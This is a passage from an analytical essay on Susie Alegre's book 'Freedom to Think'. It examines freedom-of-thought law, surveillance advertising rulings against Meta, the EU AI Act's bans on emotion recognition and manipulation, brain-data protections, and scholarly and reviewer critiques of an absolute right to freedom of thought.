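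However, human rights law can be enforced mainly against states. The best-known human rights standard for companies, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is voluntary. Alegre's argument therefore depends on states' positive obligations to protect people's rights, which she explains with a case about stray dogs.

In 2000 a pack of stray dogs attacked and badly injured 71-year-old Georgeta Stoicescu near her home in Bucharest. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had violated her right to private life, which includes physical integrity. The government knew about the problem and had not done enough about it, even though, as Alegre says, it had not set the dogs on her. Alegre thinks governments are in the same position with big technology companies, since no government can now claim to be unaware of the risks.

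The case is good authority for holding a state responsible for harm that somebody else caused, but weaker support for a ban. Bucharest's dogs had bitten thousands of people, whereas the evidence that adverts and feeds change people's minds is mixed. The right to private life is also qualified, and the Court usually leaves governments some choice about how to protect people. A court could accept that a state must act on surveillance advertising and still let it choose regulation instead of a ban.

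Laidlaw (2024), in *Technology-Facilitated Mind Hacking*, explains that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects freedom of thought only against government action, so TikTok owes its users no constitutional duty. Charter rights are not absolute, and Canadian courts will not order a government to legislate where it has passed no law. Laidlaw says this arguably conflicts with Canada's duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

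### The search for a legal test

In her papers since the book, Alegre has tried to provide a way to tell influence from manipulation, which the book lacked. In *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, Alegre (2022) proposed a UN special envoy on freedom of thought and possibly a new convention, like those on torture and slavery. She also asked the UN Human Rights Committee to update its 1993 comment on Article 18. She saw no need for new "neurorights" because existing rights already cover the mind.

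In the same paper, Alegre recommends the precautionary principle, which environmental law uses to justify action against harm that is plausible but uncertain. This suits her argument better than the absolute right does when nobody knows whether a technique works. But the version she quotes calls for action in proportion to the possible harm, and an absolute right is supposed to exclude questions of proportion.

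CIGI starts from four criteria that Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, set out in 2021: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Alegre and Shull add others, including how long the exposure lasts, whether the practice is designed to bypass reason, whether it targets a person's known weaknesses, and whether the person can realistically say no.

These are sensible questions, and most of them would count against the gambling advert. But the report does not rank the factors or specify how many must be present. A judge would have to weigh them against each other, much as in a privacy case, before deciding whether an interference had taken place. This would bring back, at an earlier stage, the balancing that an absolute right rules out.

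The Human Rights Committee has not yet issued the new comment. *Freedom of Thought and AI* (2025), a brief from the human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, also recommends that states act, but mainly through safeguards, public debate and mandatory human rights impact assessments.

### Spain's voters and political adverts

Alegre's favourite precedent comes from Spain. In 2018 the Spanish parliament allowed political parties to collect data on people's political opinions for election campaigns. The national ombudsman challenged the provision in March 2019, and the Constitutional Court struck it down that May.

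Alegre told Response-ability.tech that this was the only case she knew of in which a court had used the equivalent of freedom of thought, which Spain's constitution calls ideological freedom, against political profiling. The judges discussed that freedom but based their ruling on data protection. They objected that parliament had not specified the public interest the law served or provided adequate safeguards. A more carefully drafted law might have survived, so the ruling does not amount to an absolute ban.

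The speed of the case matters to Alegre as much as the reasoning. Spain has a human rights institution that can challenge a law without waiting for a victim to sue, and a court that can strike the law down. In many countries an individual would have to pay for the case and prove that a political party had profiled them. In Britain, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can start some court cases in its own name, but judges can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, which leaves the Act in force.

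Alegre complained to Bristol Ideas in 2022 that British parties had an exemption much like the Spanish one. The Data Protection Act 2018 still lets registered parties process data on political opinions for campaigning without consent, although people can object in writing. The United States has no federal law against political microtargeting, and its constitutional protection of speech would make one hard to defend.

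The European Union has gone much further. Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has allowed online political adverts to be targeted only with data that people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. It also forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, ethnicity or religion. Cambridge Analytica's method would break the first rule, because most of the people whose data it used had not provided it themselves.

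The regulation still allows microtargeting if the voter agrees to it. But Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided that the rules were unworkable and stopped selling all political adverts in the EU, including those that targeted nobody in particular. Parties can still post for free, and recommender algorithms still determine who sees the posts, so the part of the system that worries Alegre most is largely untouched.

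### The case against Meta

At the end of 2022, Alegre predicted in a *Wired* article, "Freedom of Thought Is a Human Right", that surveillance-based advertising would start to end in 2023. In the first week of January, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced fines of €390 million against Meta. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, had overruled the Irish regulator's more lenient view. Alegre told the Carnegie Council podcast that the Board had found the business model of Facebook and Instagram unlawful, and that she could not believe it had happened so fast.

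The decision was narrower than that. The Board rejected Meta's argument that personalised adverts were part of its contract with users and so did not require their consent, but Meta was free to look for another legal basis.

Meta first claimed a "legitimate interest" in profiling people. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this could not justify personalised adverts without consent. Norway's regulator then temporarily banned Meta from profiling Norwegians for adverts without their agreement, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban across the European Economic Area. Alegre had told Bristol Ideas that big changes might come from small places with less lobbying, as happened with Norway's ban.

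Meta responded in November 2023 with "pay or consent". Users could accept personalised adverts or pay €9.99 a month on the web, and more on a phone, to see none. In an April 2024 opinion, the Board said that large platforms would in most cases not obtain valid consent by offering only those two options. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over the same model under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. By then Meta had added a free version with less personalised adverts. In December 2025 it promised to give EU users a clearer choice, from January 2026, between full personalisation and adverts that use less of their data.

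Regulators have spent years improving how users consent to profiling, while Alegre argues that no consent could be good enough. Their changes have made profiling easier to refuse, which is worthwhile, but users who click "accept" are as exposed to it as before.

### Other limits on adverts, and the Wired forecast

Since February 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has banned online platforms from showing anyone adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health, sexual orientation or political opinions. It also bans platforms from showing profiled adverts to users they are reasonably certain are children. LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their LinkedIn groups after campaigners complained that the groups could reveal sensitive data.

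The first ban might cover a diagnosis of depression but probably not a guess that someone is bored, lonely or tired. The second covers much of what the Australian campaigners found when they bought adverts aimed at vulnerable teenagers. Both apply only to platforms, so they exclude most ordinary websites that sell advertising space through real-time bidding.

Prospect's *Susie Alegre hands off our minds* notes that campaigners have used data protection law against these auctions too. The Belgian regulator ruled in 2022 that the system behind many websites' consent pop-ups broke the law. A Brussels court upheld most of the regulator's findings in 2025, but the auctions continue.

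Britain has no equivalent of the two bans. In March 2025 Meta settled a case brought by the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll and agreed to stop using her personal data to target adverts at her. The UK's data protection regulator had supported her view that people have a right to object to such adverts. Later that year Meta introduced a paid version without adverts in Britain, so people who don't pay still get targeted adverts.

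In the United States, members of Congress introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in January 2022, but it never reached a vote. Some states have passed their own privacy laws. Maryland's, which has covered companies' use of data since April 2026, forbids them to sell sensitive data or target adverts at people under 18.

Alegre's forecast was wrong about the business but looks better on the law. In 2023, European regulators and judges rejected Meta's two main excuses for not asking people for consent. Alegre had expected such rulings to take away the money behind the technology, but they have not. Meta's advertising revenue rose from about $114 billion in 2022 to about $196 billion in 2025, and Google dropped its plan to remove other companies' tracking cookies from its Chrome browser.

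### Emotion recognition and reading faces

Alegre told Park that emotion recognition "needs to be banned" because it is an attempt to read people's minds. The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a ban. Since February 2025 it has prohibited emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply the ban to software that judges whether pupils are paying attention. A European school therefore could not use the concentration headbands that Chinese pupils wore, and an employer could not require staff to smile for a camera to enter a meeting room.

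Outside those settings the technology remains legal. A shop may still look for customers who seem to be planning a theft, and an advertiser may still study faces in front of a billboard, if they comply with data protection law. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires testing, documentation and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027 at the earliest ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

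The Act also bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as images of their faces, to work out their sexual orientation, political opinions or religion. The face scans Alegre imagined at polling stations would be illegal in the EU. But the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so Kosinski could still repeat the studies that alarmed her there if he complied with other laws. She had asked for ethics reviews to consider how other people might use the results, and for some of these studies not to happen at all.

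According to Hough, Alegre also calls for firm limits on predictive policing in her book. The Act forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Police may still use software to support a human judgment that rests on facts about actual criminal activity, or to predict where crime will happen.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation sounds more like Alegre than its other bans do, but it is probably the least useful to her. It covers subliminal, deceptive and purposefully manipulative techniques only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In CIGI's report, Alegre and Shull instead treat manipulation as harmful by definition. An explanatory passage in the Act adds that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

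Britain has no specific ban on emotion recognition. Alegre thinks the practice is probably already illegal if courts read existing law in the light of the Human Rights Act, but no court has tested this. Documents that campaigners obtained in 2024 showed that Network Rail had tried out software to estimate passengers' emotions at large stations. The United States has no federal ban either, but Illinois has required employers since 2020 to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews.

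### Brain data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and information drawn from it. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it. Girardi had bought an Emotiv headset, which records electrical activity in the brain, and complained that the American company kept his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

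The ruling protected one man's data and did not ban brain-reading headsets. It also complicates Alegre's view that the mind needs no new rights. The judges also relied on older rights to privacy and psychological integrity, but the new clause gave them something specific to apply, which courts had rarely found in the general words "freedom of thought".

Several American states, beginning with Colorado and California in 2024, have added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. These laws give people more control over the data but still let companies collect it with permission. UNESCO adopted a non-binding global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

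The closest thing to Alegre's ban predates her book. In 2010, two years after Aditi Sharma's conviction, India's Supreme Court ruled that police could not force suspects to take brain tests, lie-detector tests or truth drugs. Suspects may still volunteer, but the results alone cannot be used as evidence.

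## How reviewers received the book and where they disagree with it

Most reviewers liked *Freedom to Think*. Its publisher, Atlantic, lists it as a 2022 book of the year in both the Financial Times and the Daily Telegraph. Hilary Sutcliffe repeated both choices when she interviewed Alegre for the Carnegie Council podcast, although she may have taken them from the publisher. In 2023 the Royal Society of Literature shortlisted the book for its £10,000 Christopher Bland Prize, for a novelist or non-fiction writer first published at 50 or over (BroadwayWorld, *The Royal Society of Literature's RSL Christopher Bland Prize Shortlist Revealed*, 2023). The winner was Paterson Joseph's novel *The Secret Diaries of Charles Ignatius Sancho*.

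Atlantic also says the book was longlisted for the Moore Prize, which supports authors who help people understand human rights, but the publisher is the only source for this. Kitaab's *Call for Submissions-2023 Moore Prize for Human Rights Writing* (2023) names the 2022 winner as Nury Turkel's *No Escape*, about China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

Mary Fitzgerald wrote in her Financial Times review that treating data privacy as a matter of inner freedom might "capture the popular imagination", which European data protection law had failed to do. When Response-ability.tech put this line to Alegre, she said that this was why she wrote the book. It is hard to say whether she has succeeded. She told Park that the subject had become a "burgeoning area of interest", but she meant among academics, and two of the main official statements on it, from the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child and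 Ahmed Shaheed, date from 2021, before the book came out.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Book review* describes the book as one of a "flurry" of similar warnings, with a niche because of Alegre's legal expertise. Emily Hough, in the *Crisis Response Journal*, found it welcome but sobering. The Guardian's reviewer wrote that we have all "sleepwalked into this gloomy fairytale", according to an extract printed by the bookseller World of Books, though booksellers choose flattering lines. Nevil Gibson, in New Zealand's *National Business Review*, was openly hostile.

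### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

In *Facebook Knows Your Thoughts*, his piece for the Literary Review, David Anderson points out that people have always tried to work out what others are thinking and then to influence it, whether they are negotiating a deal, looking for a partner or bringing up children. The results include cults and totalitarian propaganda, but also benevolent peer pressure and government "nudge units", which steer the public towards choices that officials think are good for them. Most people want others' approval and willingly let it shape their opinions. So Alegre can't object to all influence, or even to all influence based on a guess about what somebody is thinking.

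Park pressed her on this, pointing out that every organisation of any size has a press office and asking whether anyone ever receives information that nobody has manipulated. Alegre agreed that all of it is designed to affect behaviour. She said the line between legitimate influence and unlawful manipulation depends on the facts, and that it would be a trap to expect "some magical line" for every circumstance. But she then came close to drawing one when she said that a billboard tries to persuade a certain kind of person, whereas online advertising uses insight into an individual's forum internum to change it.

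Alegre's own profession is a hard case for that distinction. She said on the Carnegie Council podcast that her job as an advocate is to persuade people, and that she hopes never to be on the wrong side of manipulation. A good barrister reads the judge's earlier rulings, watches the jurors' faces and drops an argument that is annoying them. The barrister is using insight into particular minds to change them, and somebody's liberty may depend on it. Hardly anyone would call this manipulation, probably because everyone in court knows what the barrister is doing. The jurors know which side the barrister represents, the opponent can respond, and professional rules forbid misleading the court.

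Simon McCarthy-Jones, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin who has written his own book on free thought, worries in *Freedom of thought is under threat* (2024) about persuaders who activate people's biases when they could appeal to reason. Suppose a charity posts everyone in a town the same leaflet, with a photograph of one hungry child, because donors often respond more to one child than to statistics about thousands. The leaflet is suspect by McCarthy-Jones's standard but not by Alegre's, because the charity knows nothing about the people who receive it.

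Suppose the charity buys data suggesting that a woman has just lost her mother to cancer, and emails her an appeal for cancer research that evening. Most people support the cause, but Alegre would have to condemn the email, just as she condemned microtargeting by Obama's campaign, because it does exactly what she objects to. Many people would agree that the email is intrusive, but fewer would put it in the same category as torture and slavery.

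Alegre's description covers too much when applied to personalised adverts. A hotel in Lisbon might advertise to a man who has been searching for flights there. It has guessed what he wants and is trying to change his mind about where to stay, but the advert is harmless and he can easily see why he received it. Alegre's gambling advert, aimed at someone feeling low at three in the morning, fits the same description. It is worse because it exploits a weakness and the person has no idea why it has appeared.

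Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, propose a test that takes account of such differences. They would ask:

- whether the influence is concealed;
- whether it targets a vulnerability;
- how significant the affected thought is;
- how often and for how long the influence continues.

The gambling advert does badly on the first two counts, and the Lisbon advert does well on nearly all of them. The barrister tries to influence a very significant decision, but she does it openly. The charity's email is harder to judge, because the charity hides its reason and targets a grieving woman, but only once. The test gives sensible answers in extreme cases and leaves a judge much discretion in the cases between them.

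Hough describes Alegre's account as a "sliding scale" from lawful persuasion to unlawful manipulation. That is probably a fair picture of how influence works, but a court would still have to pick a point on the scale. Mavinkurve and Lévesque (2024), in *New Technologies Challenge Freedom of Thought*, concede there is no consensus on where that point lies. They cite Alegre's book, and their paper was the first policy brief in the research project she led with Shull at CIGI.

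### Whether a right can be both absolute and broad

People constantly infer what others are thinking from their appearance. A teacher notices that a pupil is bored and changes the subject, and an employer turns down an applicant who seems resentful. If every such inference interferes with freedom of thought, and no interference is allowed, the right forbids much of ordinary social life. Alegre widens the right further when she uses the witch trials to argue that mistaken inferences also interfere with it.

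Alegre and Shull write in their CIGI report that the right is absolute but that not every influence on someone's thinking violates it. They add that free thought depends on people exchanging ideas. But they also quote page 26 of *Freedom to Think*, where Alegre writes that there can be "no balancing act" over absolute rights and that anything that interferes with inner freedom is an affront to humanity. These statements are compatible only if a great deal of influence does not count as interference.

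Legal scholars disagree about how to narrow the right. Sjors Ligthart, a Dutch legal scholar, would limit what counts as a thought. In *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?* (2025), he argues that the right mainly covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as political, philosophical and scientific convictions. He relies partly on the drafters' reasons for adding the word "thought", and also cites the European Court of Human Rights, which has repeatedly said that Article 9 protects only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". On his view, a choice of socks would generally fall outside the right. Alegre used the same example in 2017 when she wondered how far the right might stretch.

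Ligthart is replying to Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who called for reviving this "forgotten" right in 2014, three years before Alegre's first article. The two had worked together on *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2022), which says scholars still debate what the right contains. Bublitz would define "thought" broadly and ask instead how serious the interference was. A judge would consider how important the thought was and how intrusive the method used to read or change it was.

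Bublitz thinks the Court's formula is a poor guide because it comes mostly from cases about people acting on their beliefs. A conscientious objector to military service wants an exemption from a rule that binds everybody else, so judges have good reason to be strict, but an unexpressed thought generally affects nobody else. Ligthart answers that Article 9 mentions manifesting a religion or belief but not manifesting a thought, so when the Court refers to freedom of thought it must mean inner thought. But Ligthart admits that the Court has never applied the formula in a case about inner thought, so it may not have considered the question.

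The outcome strongly affects which of Alegre's examples the right would cover. Ligthart's reading would probably cover her political ones, because the Court has described an intention to vote for a particular party as "essentially a thought confined to the forum internum". That would include companies that infer how people will vote, and perhaps software that infers political views from faces. It would probably exclude the gambling advert, since feeling low at three in the morning is hardly a cogent and serious view. Under Bublitz's approach, the advert could still be challenged, and a judge would have to decide whether guessing a mood from browsing data was intrusive enough.

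Bublitz's approach also resembles how courts already apply the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, the absolute right that Alegre most often compares with freedom of thought. The European Convention allows no exceptions to this ban, but the ban covers only treatment of a certain severity. In the Isle of Man birching case, the Court reasoned that almost any punishment humiliates the offender to some extent, so it had to decide whether birching went further. It considered how bad the treatment was and refused to weigh that against birching's possible value as a deterrent. According to the Nathanson Centre's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, Bublitz says the drafters understood freedom of thought as absolute in a similar sense, because states could not balance it against their own interests.

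This is probably the best answer to the charge that Alegre's right is impossible. A right can apply to every kind of thought and still be absolute if courts act only on serious interferences. But Alegre would have to accept that much everyday targeted advertising falls below that threshold. It would also be harder to argue that a technique violates the right even when it fails, because a failed attempt will rarely be a serious interference.

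Ligthart goes further in *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), where he challenges the assumption that current law makes the right completely absolute and argues that it should not be.

Court decisions from around the world offer limited help. *The Cambridge Handbook of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, edited by Patrick O'Callaghan and Bethany Shiner, surveys eighteen countries and three regional treaties. In *How does the law protect our thoughts?*, O'Callaghan and Shiner (2025) say that there is no consensus on what the right protects, but they draw a minimum list of prohibitions from the survey. Nobody may force a thought on someone, forbid or punish a thought, or make a person disclose one. The list also rules out "unduly intrusive or inappropriate investigation" of thoughts and "impermissible manipulation". This is close to Alegre's three elements,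 but the words "unduly" and "impermissible" leave open the question that reviewers keep asking her.

O'Callaghan and Shiner write in *Mapping and Implementing Legal Protection of the Right to Freedom of Thought* that only the courts of Japan and Colombia have given the right specific content. In Japan the right does not extend to all mental activity. Colombia's Constitutional Court says that neither the state nor third parties should discover a person's thoughts without consent or interfere with their cognitive processes. This is much closer to what Alegre wants, since third parties would include companies. The constitutions of Zambia and Mauritius, however, make freedom of thought a qualified right and expressly let people consent to having it hindered.

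In a chapter of the handbook, McCarthy-Jones and Walmsley argue for more protection. They point out that people do some of their thinking outside their heads, for instance in conversation, which they call "thoughtspeech". They would give absolute protection to thoughtspeech that concerns the search for truth and to thinking outside the head that relates to self-government. O'Callaghan and Shiner doubt that this could work, because other people's interests matter once someone speaks or acts.

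The proposal could help Alegre with a problem. She confines absolute protection to the inner life, but the profiles she objects to come from searches, posts and purchases, which are outside it. If typing a private question into a search engine is part of thinking, then a company that studies the question comes closer to reading a mind. But accepting this would make the right even broader, and so even harder to keep absolute.

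Alegre has had some influence on this debate. O'Callaghan and Shiner cite her 2017 article for the concern that recommender and advertising systems can nudge people without their noticing. Yildirim-Vranckaert uses her interpretation of the three elements, but finds that absolute protection has so far been effective only in theory. Ligthart and Bublitz disagree with each other, mainly about brain technology and how to interpret treaties.

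### Whether law is the right tool

Gibson thinks Alegre's book is an example of overreach in human rights law. In his view, lawyers have tried to give everyone everything imaginable, from housing to protection against unemployment, without regard to economic realities. He suggests returning control of human rights to moral philosophers. But his complaint about cost applies better to housing than to freedom of thought, an old liberal freedom that governments can largely respect by leaving people alone. He also observes that few members of the UN Human Rights Council are functioning democracies. The Council is a political body of governments, whereas Alegre relies on courts and on the Human Rights Committee, whose members are independent experts.

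Gibson also makes fun of the Romanian case, writing that a woman "wants to make protection from roaming dogs into a human right". The woman, Georgeta Stoicescu, had already won her case under the existing right to private life eleven years before his review.

He is more convincing when he complains about how many things worry Alegre, including health trackers, crime prevention and contact tracing in a pandemic. He picks out the We-Vibe 4 Plus, a vibrator that two New Zealand hackers found was sending intimate data to its manufacturer. In 2017 the company agreed to pay about C$4 million to settle a lawsuit that customers had brought under ordinary privacy and consumer law. It is not clear what we gain by calling a problem an attack on freedom of thought when existing law can deal with it.

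Prospect's reviewer largely agrees with Alegre but doubts that law can solve the whole problem. Law governs relations between people, whereas thought is deeply private, which may be why courts have struggled with it. The reviewer still concludes that law may be one of the best tools against powerful companies because it is binding and enforceable. They want lawmakers to separate freedom of thought from freedom of religion and expression, which have far more case law, and to think harder about informed consent. Governments may lack the expertise to enforce such laws, however, because technology companies pay so much more than regulators. The reviewer also treats Facebook's experiment on emotions as proof that companies can manipulate mental states, but the measured effects were tiny.

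Another worry is that a ban on manipulation would need an official to decide what counts as manipulation, and that this official might run something like the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Alegre told Park that arguments about freedom of expression are "mostly red herrings", because she is concerned with how platforms distribute messages and not with their content. She thinks this approach avoids disputes over whose thoughts are right.

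This is a good answer for advertising, because a law against using profiles to target people applies to true and false adverts alike, and no official has to judge their content. The answer is harder to apply to feeds. Alegre objects when platforms show more conspiracy theories to people who are susceptible to them. A regulator could stop platforms from using data about who is susceptible without defining a conspiracy theory, but a rule against promoting conspiracy theories would require somebody to decide which theories qualify.

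In the same interview, Alegre also went beyond distribution, saying that people cannot think freely without reliable information and that a "warped version" of it can manipulate their thoughts. A court enforcing this would have to decide which versions were warped. O'Callaghan and Shiner warn that some political actors already invoke freedom of thought to control public debate, and point to recent bills in Brazil that their sponsors apparently presented as being for the public good.
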